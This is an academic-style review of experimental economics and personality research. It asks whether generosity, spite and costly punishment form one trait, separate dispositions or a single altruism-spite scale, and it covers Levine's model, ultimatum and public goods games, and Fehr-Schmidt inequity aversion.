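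Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game receives an offer of 2 out of 10. Accepting is worth $2 + 8w$ to her, because the proposer keeps 8, and rejecting is worth nothing. She therefore rejects if $w$ is below −0.25. A dictator who passes on one unit loses 1 and gains $w$, so she gives if $w$ is above 1. The table applies the same calculation to other choices in games that strangers play once.

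| Choice | Own payoff | Others' payoff | Weight required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give one for one in the dictator game | −1 | +1 | Above 1 |
| Contribute a point in the four-player public goods game | −0.6 | +1.2 | Above 0.5 |
| Reject 2 out of 10 | −2 | −8 | Below −0.25 |
| Pay to punish at 1:3 | −1 | −3 | Below −0.33 |
| Pay to punish at 1:1 | −1 | −1 | Below −1 |

On this view, people give only if they put a positive weight on the other person's payoff and harm only if that weight is negative, so nobody does both. People who give should therefore reject offers and punish less often than people who don't.

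The figure for the dictator game becomes more plausible if we assume that extra money matters less to people the more they have. Without this assumption, the figure is a weight above 1, which describes a person who cares more about a stranger than about herself and would hand over everything. If utility is instead $\sqrt{x} + w\sqrt{y}$, a dictator with $w = 0.5$ and 10 to divide gives away 2. She still never rejects an offer, so the prediction about givers holds.

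A more serious problem is that a fixed weight doesn't depend on what the other person did. It implies that someone who would pay at 1:3 to punish a free rider would be equally willing to punish a contributor, yet Fehr and Gächter found that punishment fell mainly on free riders. Rejections of generous offers don't fit either. Rejecting 6 out of 10 requires a weight below −1.5 and rejecting 8 requires one below −4, so such rejections should become rarer as offers rise. But in the populations where Henrich and colleagues saw people reject offers of more than half the stake, these rejections became more common as offers rose.

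### Levine's repair

*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) showed that a fixed weight does not easily explain even ordinary ultimatum offers, using data that Roth and colleagues had collected in four countries. Levine used only the last of ten rounds, when players had had time to learn. Of the proposers, who each had $10 to divide, 28% demanded about $5 for themselves, 52% about $6 and 20% about $7 or more. Responders accepted all of the $5 demands, 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the $7 demands.

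Levine assumed that the population consists of altruistic, normal and spiteful people, that proposers and responders come from the same population, and that everyone plays the best strategy given what the others do. The altruists demand $5, the normal people $6 and the spiteful people $7. If 65% of responders accept the remaining $3 when a proposer demands $7, all the altruists but only some of the normal people must be accepting. The normal people must therefore be indifferent, so $3 + 7w = 0$ and the weight they put on the proposer's money is −0.43. But a proposer with that weight should demand $7 rather than $6, because after allowing for the risk of rejection, demanding $7 is worth 3.71 to him and demanding $6 is worth 3.43. The rejections therefore imply more spite than the demands do, and Levine could not remove this contradiction by trying several other distributions of weights.

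His solution was to let the weight depend on how kind the other person seems to be. Player $i$'s utility becomes

$$v_i = u_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{a_i + \lambda a_j}{1 + \lambda}\,u_j$$

where $u_i$ is the player's own money, $u_j$ is another player's, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their altruism coefficients, which lie between −1 and 1. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the other player's altruism matters. If $\lambda$ is zero, this is the fixed weight again. Players can't observe each other's coefficients, so they infer them from behaviour, and a greedy demand is a sign of spite.

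Many combinations of values fit the ultimatum data. Levine settled on a $\lambda$ of 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for the spiteful 20%, −0.22 for the normal 52% and 0.29 for the altruistic 28%. When a normal responder meets a normal proposer, her weight on his payoff is −0.22 and she accepts $4. When she meets a spiteful proposer, it is

$$\frac{-0.22 + 0.45 \times (-0.9)}{1.45} = -0.43$$

and she no longer cares whether she takes $3 or leaves it. An altruist's weight falls too, from 0.29 towards another altruist to −0.08 towards a spiteful proposer, which is low enough for her to reject 50 cents out of $10. So in Levine's model, unlike the fixed-weight version, a generous person sometimes punishes.

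The altruists' coefficient comes from a different game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to grab most of a pot of money or pass and let it double. Among those who reached the last move, 18% passed, which cost them $1.60 and gave the other player an extra $5.60. An altruist who is indifferent between grabbing and passing has a coefficient of 1.60/5.60, or 0.29. Levine then used the earlier moves to test his model, with no parameters left to adjust. Under the model, players fell short of the best choice by about 1.5 cents per game on average, compared with 14.5 cents under the assumption that everyone was selfish.

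His estimates also predict contributions in a public goods game fairly well. They imply that the altruists contribute when each token returns 0.75 to every player, and that nobody contributes when it returns 0.3. At the higher return, final-round contributions averaged 29% of the maximum in groups of four and 24% in groups of ten. At the lower return, they averaged zero in groups of four and 7% in groups of ten. However, most contributors gave only part of what they had, whereas the model implies that players give all or nothing. For the same reason, as Levine acknowledges, it implies that nobody gives anything in the dictator game.

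### Whether reciprocity adds a second dimension

Levine's formula gives one person different weights for different targets, but it still ranks people on a single scale, because everyone has the same $\lambda$ and people differ only in $a$. When two people face the same greedy proposer, the one with the lower $a$ always has the lower weight and is more willing to reject. The formula therefore still predicts that generous people punish less, as long as everyone faces the same offence. In a population with Levine's three types, only the altruists contribute to the public good at the higher return and only the spiteful people reject an offer of $4 out of $10, so the correlation between contributing and rejecting would be −0.31.

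The prediction fails if people also differ in how much they respond to unkindness. Take a woman with $a = 0.29$ and $\lambda = 1$. Her weight on a proposer with a coefficient of −0.9 is −0.31, so she rejects an offer of 2 out of 10. A man with $a = 0$ and $\lambda = 0$ accepts it. Here the more generous person punishes, and describing the two people takes two numbers each. If generous people tended to have a high $\lambda$, giving and punishing could even be positively correlated, as the theory of strong reciprocity predicts.

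So the reciprocity term amounts to a second dimension only if $\lambda$ varies between people, which it probably does. Levine's evidence can't show whether it does, because he matched the frequencies of choices in separate experiments with different participants. He assumed that the altruists in one experiment were the same sort of people as the altruists in the next.

Levine's estimates also imply a lot of unprovoked spite. A normal person puts a weight of −0.22 on the payoff of a stranger of average kindness, and a spiteful person puts −0.69 on it. At these weights, 72% of people would pay 20 cents to destroy a stranger's dollar, and a fifth would pay more than 60 cents. Levine calls the size of the spiteful group surprising.

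He suggests a good test in which someone chooses either $3 for herself and $7 for another person, or nothing for both, with no proposer who could have offended her. By his estimates, the share who choose nothing should fall from 35% to 20%, because normal people would now take the money. If it fell to nearly zero, most rejections would be retaliation, and the large spiteful group would be an artefact of measuring spite in a game that gives people a reason to be angry.

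Levine already knew of one result that did not fit his estimates well. In a one-off four-player game run by Van Huyck and colleagues, people could harm each other, but very few did. Levine considered whether spite is really competitiveness, which might be weaker when there are more rivals, but his model still predicted too much spite when he divided its coefficients by the number of opponents. He took the result as evidence that people retaliate for reasons beyond what an action reveals about someone's character. Money-burning games, in which a large minority destroy a stranger's money, are easier to reconcile with his estimates.

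### Spitefulness in personality research

Psychologists have mostly studied spite with questionnaires. For *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) wrote 31 statements about harming someone in ways that also harm oneself, and kept the 17 that best distinguished spiteful people from others. One describes being willing to take a punch so that someone you dislike gets two. They gave the statements to 946 students and 297 adults recruited online.

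People who agreed with more of the statements also described themselves as more callous, a trait psychologists treat as part of psychopathy (the correlation was 0.65 among students and 0.71 among the other adults). They also reported more Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate and deceive (0.47 and 0.40), and less guilt (−0.51 and −0.48), and they were less agreeable (about −0.4 in both groups). This is roughly what one would expect if spite were the far end of not caring about others.

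However, the scale doesn't isolate a dislike of strangers' gains. Two of the 17 statements describe accepting some harm so that people get the punishment they deserve, and a strong reciprocator could agree with both. Most of the rest involve someone the respondent already dislikes or who has just annoyed her, such as a neighbour who complains about her music. A person who is kind to strangers but bears grudges could score quite high.

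In *Spitefulness and envy*, Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025) link spitefulness to malicious envy, and suggest that the connection is partly due to a view of fairness that centres on one's own treatment and disregards that of others. If so, spite may depend on whether the other person is better off than oneself, which a single weight on that person's payoff can't capture.

In 2018, Moshagen and colleagues proposed that psychopathy, sadism, spitefulness and similar traits share a common core, which they called the dark factor of personality. They defined it as a tendency to maximise one's own utility while disregarding, accepting or deliberately causing losses to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The definition covers people who give others' welfare zero weight and disregard their losses, as well as people who give it negative weight and want them to lose. Spite fits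 only if the satisfaction of hurting someone counts as utility, because a spiteful person ends up with less money.

### From questionnaires to behaviour

Correlations between questionnaires show which descriptions of themselves people tend to accept together. Some of the correlation comes from the method, because a person who plays down her faults on one questionnaire will probably do so on the next. Marcus and colleagues list their reliance on self-report as a limitation. Questionnaires also don't measure how much someone would pay to harm another person. Two people might both agree that they would pay to see a rival fail, though one would pay a dollar and the other a week's wages. And a correlation between callousness and spitefulness doesn't test the generous end of the scale, because someone who isn't callous may still give nothing away.

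*The Dispositional Essence of Proactive Social Preferences* (Hilbig, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the dark factor with choices about real money. Each of 2,707 German adults made six decisions about dividing points between themselves and an anonymous stranger. In one decision, a participant could take 100 points and leave the stranger 50, or take 85 and leave the stranger 15. The second option gives up 15 points to deprive the stranger of 35, which makes sense only for someone who gives the stranger's points a weight below −0.43.

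Participants had filled in the dark factor questionnaire about 110 days earlier, so a passing mood can't explain the results. Those with higher scores put less weight on the stranger's payoff, with a correlation of about −0.27. The scores explain only about 7% of the variation, though that is respectable for a questionnaire. Hilbig and colleagues also tested 58 other traits and beliefs, including agreeableness, sadism and altruism. Only one, the belief that the world is a competitive jungle, improved the prediction by more than a trivial amount.

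This supports a single scale for how people treat strangers who have done nothing to them. However, the average participant scored 32 degrees on a measure where purely selfish choices score near zero, so the correlation probably reflects differences in generosity more than differences in spite. That average is also hard to reconcile with Levine's estimates, in which the typical person puts a negative weight on a stranger's payoff.

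The study has little bearing on punishment. Hilbig and colleagues left out vengefulness and negative reciprocity because their task gives participants nobody to retaliate against, and they say these traits might explain harmful behaviour that the dark factor doesn't. One could therefore accept a single scale for unprovoked kindness and harm and still think retaliation varies separately. That limited version predicts only that people who give more burn less money. The strict version puts all costly harm, including the punishment of cheats, on the same scale, and its prediction differs from those of the other two views.

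| View | Correlation between giving and punishing selfishness | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One trait | Positive | A preference for fairness leads to both |
| Separate dispositions | Near zero | Each has its own causes |
| One scale from altruism to spite | Negative | A low weight on others' payoffs discourages giving and encourages harm |

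## Whether people who give more also punish more

The three views predict different correlations between giving and punishing, so researchers can test them by measuring both in the same people. Most of the correlations are close to zero. That favours the view that giving and punishing are separate dispositions, provided that the measures are reliable and the samples do not combine punishers who give more with punishers who give less, which would cancel out the correlation.

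### Rejections in the ultimatum game

Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, found that people's tendency to reject unfair offers did not correlate with their prosocial behaviour in the dictator game, the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of strong reciprocity often cite these rejections as evidence that people will pay to enforce fairness. If they are right, people who reject unfair offers should also treat others fairly. The trust game result is the hardest for the theory to explain, because the theory attributes returning money and rejecting an unfair offer to the same preference for fairness.

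People who rejected more offers described themselves as more assertive. Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues suggest that responders reject unfair offers to avoid accepting an inferior position, which needn't involve any wish to help others. The impunity game, where a refusal takes nothing from the proposer, gives this some support. The loadings that Chierchia and colleagues report imply a correlation of 0.26 between refusing in that game and rejecting offers in the ultimatum game, so pride probably explains some rejections.

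The evidence that punishment is related to assertiveness is weaker than the evidence that it is unrelated to generosity. Kaltwasser, Mikac and colleagues (2017), in *No Robust Association between Static Markers of Testosterone and Facets of Socio-Economic Decision Making*, asked 175 adults in Germany to accept or reject 288 divisions of 10 cents. They measured prosociality mainly with choices about dividing money with a stranger, and estimated the relations between the underlying factors, which reduces the effect of random error. More assertive people did not reject significantly more often. More prosocial people rejected slightly less often, the direction the spite view predicts.

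*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) found that adults who had shown extraordinary altruism outside the laboratory were no more likely than ordinary controls to punish unfair offers by rejecting them. Scores on an altruism questionnaire did predict punishment, but the altruists and controls scored about the same, so the questionnaire may reflect how people like to see themselves more than what they do for others.

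A small experiment that finds no correlation is weak evidence that none exists, because it could easily miss a modest one. Surveys can include far more people. In one with roughly 20,000 respondents, the correlation between self-reported positive and negative reciprocity was 0.002, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.012 to 0.016. Correcting for measurement error widens the interval only slightly, to between −0.018 and 0.023, so any correlation on questionnaires is practically zero.

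That is slightly surprising, because agreeable and conscientious people report more positive reciprocity and less negative reciprocity, according to *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*. These traits alone would produce a negative correlation between the two kinds of reciprocity, so something else presumably raises it to zero. Perhaps some people respond more strongly than others to being treated well or badly, as they would if the $\lambda$ in Levine's model varied between people. Another possibility is that some respondents agree with whatever statement they read.

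### Two factors

Ultimatum rejections are an ambiguous measure of punishment, so it helps to include games in which people pay directly to fine another player. Chierchia and colleagues included such games in their study of 198 adults. The table gives the loadings for all 12 of their measures.

| Measure | Cooperation | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in the dictator game | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| Returning money in the trust game | 0.60 | −0.03 |
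| Sending money in the trust game | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Offers in the ultimatum game | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Helping another player in the Zurich prosocial game | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| Leaving money in a common resource | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Contributing to a public good | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Donating to charity | 0.42 | −0.14 |
| Punishing as the victim | −0.05 | 0.84 |
| Punishing as a third party | 0.09 | 0.74 |
| Rejecting ultimatum offers | −0.05 | 0.59 |
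| Refusing impunity offers | 0.02 | 0.44 |

People behave consistently across different games of the same kind, as the separate-dispositions view requires. The factor loadings imply a correlation of 0.62 between punishing as a victim and punishing as a third party, but no measure loads more than 0.14 in either direction on the other factor. When Chierchia and colleagues allowed the factors to correlate, the correlation was below 0.04. With 198 people, the margin of error is at least 0.14 either way, so a weak relation is possible, but a correlation of 0.25 or higher looks unlikely.

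The number of factors is partly a matter of judgement. Three of the six statistical criteria favoured two factors and the other three favoured adding a third, which would have explained only about 5% more of the variation. But in 2014 Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand had found the same split between cooperation and punishment in other participants, calling the general tendency to cooperate a "cooperative phenotype", and Böckler and colleagues had found a similar pair of factors.

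Chierchia and colleagues also tested whether giving and punishing have different causes by changing people's motives before they played. They told one group that they would soon spend ten minutes with puppies, to get therapy dogs used to strangers. They told another group that a personality test had picked them to lead a project, and that their evaluations would determine their subordinates' pay. A control group expected to read a text. None of this happened, but the people expecting puppies reported feeling more caring, and the supposed leaders more powerful.

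The table shows how far each motive moved the factor scores, whose units are close to a standard deviation.

| Comparison | Cooperation (95% interval) | Punishment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Care against control | 0.47 (0.12 to 0.83) | −0.23 (−0.60 to 0.13) |
| Power against control | 0.24 (−0.11 to 0.58) | 0.13 (−0.23 to 0.49) |

If one trait caused both cooperation and punishment, making people more caring should have increased both. It increased cooperation by about 0.47, while the interval for punishment rules out an increase of more than 0.13. This is good evidence that people can become more generous without becoming more punitive.

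The evidence about power is weaker. Powerful participants punished more than caring ones (the difference was 0.36, with an interval that just reaches zero), but not significantly more than the control group. If anything, they also cooperated slightly more than the control group. The difference in punishment between powerful and caring participants appeared only among men, but Chierchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't show that power increases punishment without affecting giving.

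### Free riders who pay to punish

Public goods games allow a more direct test, because strong reciprocity theorists developed their account of punishment largely from them. Eriksson and colleagues reanalysed Herrmann and colleagues' games, which involved 1,120 people in 16 cities. Everyone played ten rounds without punishment and then ten with it, so fear of fines could not affect contributions in the early rounds. Within each group of four, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a player's contributions in those early rounds and how often she later used her opportunities to punish low contributors.

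The average correlation was −0.01, and the variation between groups implies a 95% interval of about −0.08 to 0.06. The comparison is between members of the same group, so differences between cities can't produce or hide the result. In a new experiment with 160 people in Sweden, the average correlation was 0.09.

People were again consistent in how much they punished. In the 16 cities, those who often fined low contributors also tended to fine high contributors, with an average correlation of 0.29. The Swedish experiment added a game in which each player decided how much of another player's money to contribute. A large contribution benefited the group at the expense of the player whose money it was. Players who often punished in the ordinary game also tended to punish in this one (correlation 0.30), though here they mostly fined people for contributing too much of another player's money.

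Some players had fined low contributors in the ordinary game but never high ones, as a strong reciprocator should. In the new game, even among these players, 60% fined someone at least once for making a high contribution on their behalf, and only 37% fined someone for making a low one. Their earlier fines had helped the group, but concern for the group apparently did not motivate them.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, by Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), separates willingness to cooperate from beliefs about what others will do. A player who contributes nothing may be selfish, or may be willing to match others but expect them to give nothing. Weber and colleagues therefore asked students at the University of Nottingham how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the rest of their group. They classified students as conditional cooperators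 if they gave more when others gave more, and as free riders if they gave nothing whatever the others did. They left everyone else out of the comparison.

The students then played one round with new partners. In the first experiment, which had 184 participants, some groups could not punish and others could punish at a ratio of 1:2. In the groups without punishment, the conditional cooperators contributed an average of 7.4 out of 20 and the free riders 1.9. A second experiment gave 272 participants a ratio of either 1:3 or 1:1, chosen at random after they had contributed. Nobody played again, so punishers could not profit later from a fine. The table includes only people who had met someone who contributed less than they did, and shows how many of them paid to fine that person.

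| Ratio of fee to fine | Conditional cooperators who punished | Free riders who punished |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2 | 44% | 57% |
| 1:3 | 60% | 71% |
| 1:1 | 29% | 39% |

The free riders punished at least as often as the conditional cooperators, although strong reciprocity predicts that they should hardly ever punish. The two groups also spent similar amounts on punishment and reported similar levels of anger. With the three comparisons combined, free riders were about 11 percentage points more likely to punish, with a 95% interval of roughly −4 to 27. The result did not depend on how strictly Weber and colleagues defined a conditional cooperator. In their supplementary analysis, people who matched others' contributions more closely were no more likely to punish.

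However, the percentages and test statistics imply that the table covers only 47 of the 98 free riders in the three conditions, including seven at 1:2. The rest met nobody who had contributed less than they had, presumably often because they had given little or nothing themselves. In the first experiment, no free rider fined anyone who had contributed at least as much as he had, so those who still gave nothing under threat of punishment fined nobody.

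The comparison depends heavily on whether people had the opportunity to punish a lower contributor. About 26% of all 98 free riders punished one, compared with 35% of the 200 conditional cooperators. Anyone who ignored opportunity would conclude that cooperators punish more.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021), in *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans shows that punishment is not an altruistic trait*, made a minority of their 420 participants immune to punishment. The other players could still be fined and kept contributing a lot. If the immune players were conditional cooperators, they should have kept contributing too, but on average they learned to stop. Many of them still continued to punish.

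This is a clear dissociation, since removing the threat of punishment reduced contributions but left a lot of punishment in place. It is less clear why the immune players punished. In a game with several rounds, they might have profited from scaring others into contributing, and nobody could punish them in return. Weber and colleagues' experiment had only one round, which rules out that motive, so the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone.

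### How a real link could be hidden

Random error could be masking a link. Someone who would normally give away 4 out of 10 may give 6 because she is in a good mood, or 0 because she misread the instructions. If $R_g$ and $R_p$ are the reliabilities of the measures of giving and punishing, meaning each one's correlation with itself when the same people repeat it, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_g R_p}$$

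If the measures of giving and punishing each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 between giving and punishing appears as 0.2. A study with 100 participants would fail to detect a correlation of that size about half the time, and a researcher might then reasonably but wrongly report that the two were unrelated.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the true correlation. The limits in the table are the top of each confidence interval, corrected on the assumption that both reliabilities are 0.5.

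| Data | Observed correlation | 95% interval | Highest plausible true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, Norway | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, Sweden | 0.09 | −0.09 to 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Eriksson and colleagues, 16 cities | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.12 |

The two smaller samples are compatible with a substantial correlation, such as the 0.25 that strong reciprocity could produce in a population where most people cooperate without punishing. The data from the 16 cities are compatible with a correlation that large only if both measures had reliabilities of about 0.24 or lower, which seems unlikely for contributions added up over ten rounds.

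Chierchia and colleagues' results also suggest that noise is not the main reason giving and punishment correlate so weakly. The two factors account for 36% of the variation in dictator giving and 70% of the variation in punishment by victims. Random error can't be shared between games, so the reliabilities of these measures must be at least 0.36 and 0.70. At those values, a true correlation of 0.4 would still appear as 0.2, but the factor loadings imply a correlation of practically zero.

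### Whether different punishers cancel out

If people who give more punish more in one group but less in another, the two correlations can cancel out in the whole sample, and better measurement would not help. When the two groups have the same averages and the same spread, the overall correlation is the average of the correlations within each, weighted by size. The overall correlation can also be zero if the most and the least generous people both punish often and those in between rarely do, because it measures only a straight-line trend.

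Opposing groups seem to offset each other in ultimatum rejections, as altruistic and spiteful punishers did in Yamagishi and colleagues' 2017 study. *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* also attributes some behaviour in the game to spite and links it to impatience. A correlation based on rejections alone would therefore misrepresent both groups.

The results for fines are harder to explain this way. The two kinds of punisher would have to be nearly balanced in Norway, in Nottingham and on average across 16 cities. In a 60:40 mixture with correlations of 0.3 and −0.3, the overall correlation would be 0.06, about the highest value consistent with the 16-city data. If the correlations within each group were weaker, the balance could be less exact, but the correlations would also matter less. If third-party punishers were typically generous and victims who punish typically were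 not, separating the two behaviours should also have shown the difference. In Chierchia and colleagues' data, third-party punishment loads 0.09 on cooperation and punishment by victims loads −0.05, a small difference in the expected direction.

Weber and colleagues found that conditional cooperators and free riders may behave differently even when they punish the same amount. In their first experiment, conditional cooperators became about 1 percentage point more likely to punish a low contributor per token contributed by the other two group members, while free riders became less likely to by a similar amount. Cooperators may have taken the others' generosity as a sign of a norm worth enforcing. Free riders' fines also rose with their envy and jealousy, but both relations were weaker and not statistically significant among the cooperators.

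Both differences come from a small group of free riders and would need replicating before anyone relied on them. But people may well punish equally often for different reasons. Claessens and colleagues (2026) examine this possibility with a battery of games in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*.

### Which predictions fail

In public goods games, contributions made without any threat of punishment don't predict who will fine low contributors, and about half of the free riders who had a chance to fine someone did so. Generous people don't reject more offers in ultimatum games either, although rejections are a poor measure of a wish to enforce fairness. Raihani and Bshary conclude that such results refute the assumption that punishers are also cooperators. That is right as a general rule, but third-party punishment may still be weakly linked to generosity. It has a small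 positive loading on cooperation in one sample, and in another it distinguishes more prosocial rejecters of ultimatum offers from less prosocial ones.

Strong reciprocators may still exist. About 35% of Weber and colleagues' conditional cooperators paid to fine someone who had contributed less, though they had nothing to gain from it. But it is a mistake to infer from a person's cooperation that she will punish, or from her punishing that she would cooperate without a threat.

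The strict version of the spite view fails as well. At 1:1, 29% of conditional cooperators with someone below them paid for a fine, and no single fixed weight on other people's payoffs can explain both their contributions and their fines. Levine's version allows a generous person to punish, but his estimates imply a correlation of −0.31 between contributing and rejecting. With reliabilities of 0.5, that correlation would appear as about −0.16. If the same relation held for fines, −0.16 would be well outside the interval of −0.08 to 0.06 from the 16 cities. A weaker negative relation is still possible for ultimatum rejections, given Kaltwasser and colleagues' result.

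The evidence on punishing selfishness therefore best fits the view that giving and punishing are separate dispositions. The milder version of the spite view, which puts only unprovoked kindness and unprovoked harm on one scale, is still possible because hardly any of these measures let people harm someone who had done nothing wrong. Free riders who punish may do so because they hate having less than others, even though they don't mind having more.

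## Whether dislike of being behind goes with dislike of being ahead

The best-known economic model of fairness gives separate weights to the dislike of having less than others and the dislike of having more, so a person can have one without the other. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, assume that a person who receives $x$ while someone else receives $y$ has the utility

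$$U = x - \alpha \max(y - x,\, 0) - \beta \max(x - y,\, 0)$$

The envy parameter $\alpha$ is how much a person loses for each unit she is behind someone else, and the guilt parameter $\beta$ is how much she loses for each unit she is ahead. In a larger group, she compares herself with each of the others and averages the losses.

Fehr and Schmidt assume $\beta$ is at least zero and below 1, since someone with a $\beta$ of 1 would throw away a dollar to reduce her lead by a dollar. They put no upper limit on $\alpha$, but assume it is at least as large as $\beta$, so that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. They base this partly on a study by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, whose participants ranked divisions of money between themselves and another person. The participants strongly disliked being behind, and many also disliked being ahead, but less.

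The inequity aversion formula does not require people with a high $\alpha$ to have a high $\beta$. If both weights come from a single taste for equality, as the name suggests, they should be positively correlated. If people instead differ on one scale from altruism to spite, the correlation should be negative. A person gives the other's payoff a weight of $-\alpha$ when behind and $\beta$ when ahead, so an altruist would have a negative $\alpha$ and a positive $\beta$. If the two dislikes are separate dispositions, the correlation should be near zero.

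Fehr and Schmidt's explanation of cooperation depends on whether the two dislikes go together. In their model, groups cooperate if they contain enough people who both contribute, which takes a high $\beta$, and punish, which takes a high $\alpha$. For simplicity, they assumed that the two weights were perfectly correlated, though they admitted this was not fully realistic. They then calculated that 61% of randomly drawn groups of four could sustain cooperation under the conditions of Fehr and Gächter's experiment. If the weights are independent, the same calculation gives about 24%.

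### Measuring the two weights

Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game receives an offer of 2 out of 10. If she accepts, she is 6 behind the proposer and her utility is $2 - 6\alpha$. Rejecting gives her zero, so she rejects when $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3.

A dictator who can keep 10 or split it 5–5 has a utility of $10 - 10\beta$ if he keeps everything and 5 if he splits, so he splits when $\beta$ exceeds 1/2. Even if he can divide the money any way he likes, the formula implies that he gives half or nothing. But about 60% of the dictators in an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt suggest that people may mind each extra unit of advantage more as their lead grows, which would explain these gifts.

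The formula also applies to fines. Paying 1 to take 3 from someone further ahead narrows the gap by 2, which is worth it if $\alpha$ exceeds 1/2. Paying 1 to take 1 leaves the gap unchanged, so a person who follows the formula never does it, however large her $\alpha$. Some of the free riders in Weber and colleagues' experiment did pay at this rate, so envy in Fehr and Schmidt's sense cannot be their only reason for punishing.

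### Both weights in the same people

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether the two weights go together by having 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, none of them economists, play four two-player games. The participants played each game once and learned no results until the end, when the experimenters paid them for one randomly chosen game.

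In the ultimatum game, participants said whether they would accept each possible offer from £0 to £20. Someone who rejects £5 and accepts £6 is presumably indifferent at about £5.50, which implies an $\alpha$ of 0.61. In a modified dictator game, they chose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the other person, and an equal payment to both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. Someone who switches to the equal payment when it reaches £8 each would give up about £12 for equality, which implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6. Blanco and colleagues left out the eleven participants who had no single switching point in one of these games.

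Among the remaining 61, the correlation between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ was −0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.28 to 0.22. The sample is small and the measures are noisy, so a modest relation in either direction is possible. But if a strong taste for equality produced both weights, the correlation should have been visibly positive. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that nobody's $\beta$ would be larger than their $\alpha$, but this was true of 23 of the 61 (38%). If the two weights were independent and followed the distributions Fehr and Schmidt proposed, it would be true of 33%.

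Someone's behaviour when ahead is therefore a poor guide to their behaviour when behind. In this sample, 69% refused £4 out of £20, and 56% preferred £10 each to keeping £20 for themselves. If the two choices are unrelated, about 30% of people would keep the whole £20 rather than share it equally with a stranger, but refuse £4 when a stranger offered it. Another 17% would share equally and accept the £4.

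### Right about the group, wrong about the person

Blanco and colleagues then used each person's weights to predict four other choices. Two were the person's offer in the ultimatum game and their contribution to a public good that returned £0.70 to each of the two players for every pound contributed. The other two came from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Two cooperators get £14 each, and two defectors get £10 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets £17 and the cooperator gets £7. If the first player cooperates, the second has a utility of 14 from cooperating and $17 - 10\beta$ from defecting, so she should cooperate if her $\beta$ is above 0.3.

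The table compares the number of people who should have made each choice with the number who did. The last two columns show how common the choice was among those who should have made it and among everyone else.

| Choice | Who should make it | Number who should | Number who did | Rate among those who should | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half in the ultimatum game | $\beta$ above 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 55% | 42% |
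| Contribute nothing to the public good | $\beta$ below 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 35% | 24% |
| Cooperate as first mover | $\alpha$ below 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 33% | 35% |
| Return the first mover's cooperation | $\beta$ above 0.3 | 41 | 23 | 46% | 20% |

For the first three choices, the predicted and actual totals are close enough that the differences could be chance, but the model does little or nothing to predict which people made each choice. In the fourth case, far fewer people returned cooperation than the model predicts, but those who did tended to have a higher $\beta$ (the correlation was 0.34). This correlation makes sense because a second mover who sees cooperation is in much the same position as a dictator, able to take more for herself at the expense of someone who can no longer respond.

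Some of the model's errors about individuals may come from people's beliefs about what others will do. A selfish proposer might offer half because he fears rejection, and a first mover's choice depends on what she expects the second to do. But beliefs can't explain the error about public goods. In the model, someone with a $\beta$ below 0.3 should contribute nothing whatever she expects, yet 13 of the 20 people in this group contributed.

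A researcher who looked only at group data would probably miss this. When Blanco and colleagues fitted a single pair of weights to everyone's choices, they got an $\alpha$ of 0.91 and a $\beta$ of 0.38, both close to the averages that Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. These figures would look much the same whether each person disliked inequality in both directions or some people minded being behind and others minded being ahead. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the model fits groups because it captures different motives in different games, and fails for individuals because those motives are only weakly correlated.

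Some evidence supports a link. Eleven people were consistently uncooperative, offering less than half, defecting in both roles, and contributing less than half of their money. They also accepted significantly lower offers than the others did, as one would expect if people who don't cooperate also don't punish. But proposers who would themselves reject low offers tended to offer more (a correlation of 0.40), perhaps because they expected other people to be like them. Blanco and colleagues picked out the eleven partly by their low offers, so the eleven's expectations about rejection may explain why they accepted less.

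### Whether rejection measures envy or anger

An offer of 2 out of 10 leaves the responder behind, but it also gives her a reason to be angry with the proposer. A high $\alpha$ could therefore reflect negative reciprocity rather than a general dislike of having less. Fehr and Schmidt accept this, and say that their weights can represent concern about intentions as well as equality, because people usually infer bad intentions from unequal offers.

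In an experiment by Blount, some responders received offers from a proposer and others from a random device. Some people rejected unequal offers even from the device, so anger at a proposer can't explain every rejection. But responders demanded significantly more when a proposer had chosen the offer. An $\alpha$ calculated from ordinary ultimatum games is therefore too high to measure envy alone.

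Blanco and colleagues' data allow a similar but less controlled comparison. A responder who rejects an offer of £20 leaves both players with nothing, when she could have had £20 and left only the proposer with nothing. Participants chose between the same two outcomes in the modified dictator game. Only two chose nothing for both as dictators, but as responders seven rejected every offer above some amount greater than half the £20, including the full £20. Blanco and colleagues treat these rejections as cheap talk, because responders could be almost certain that nobody would offer them so much.

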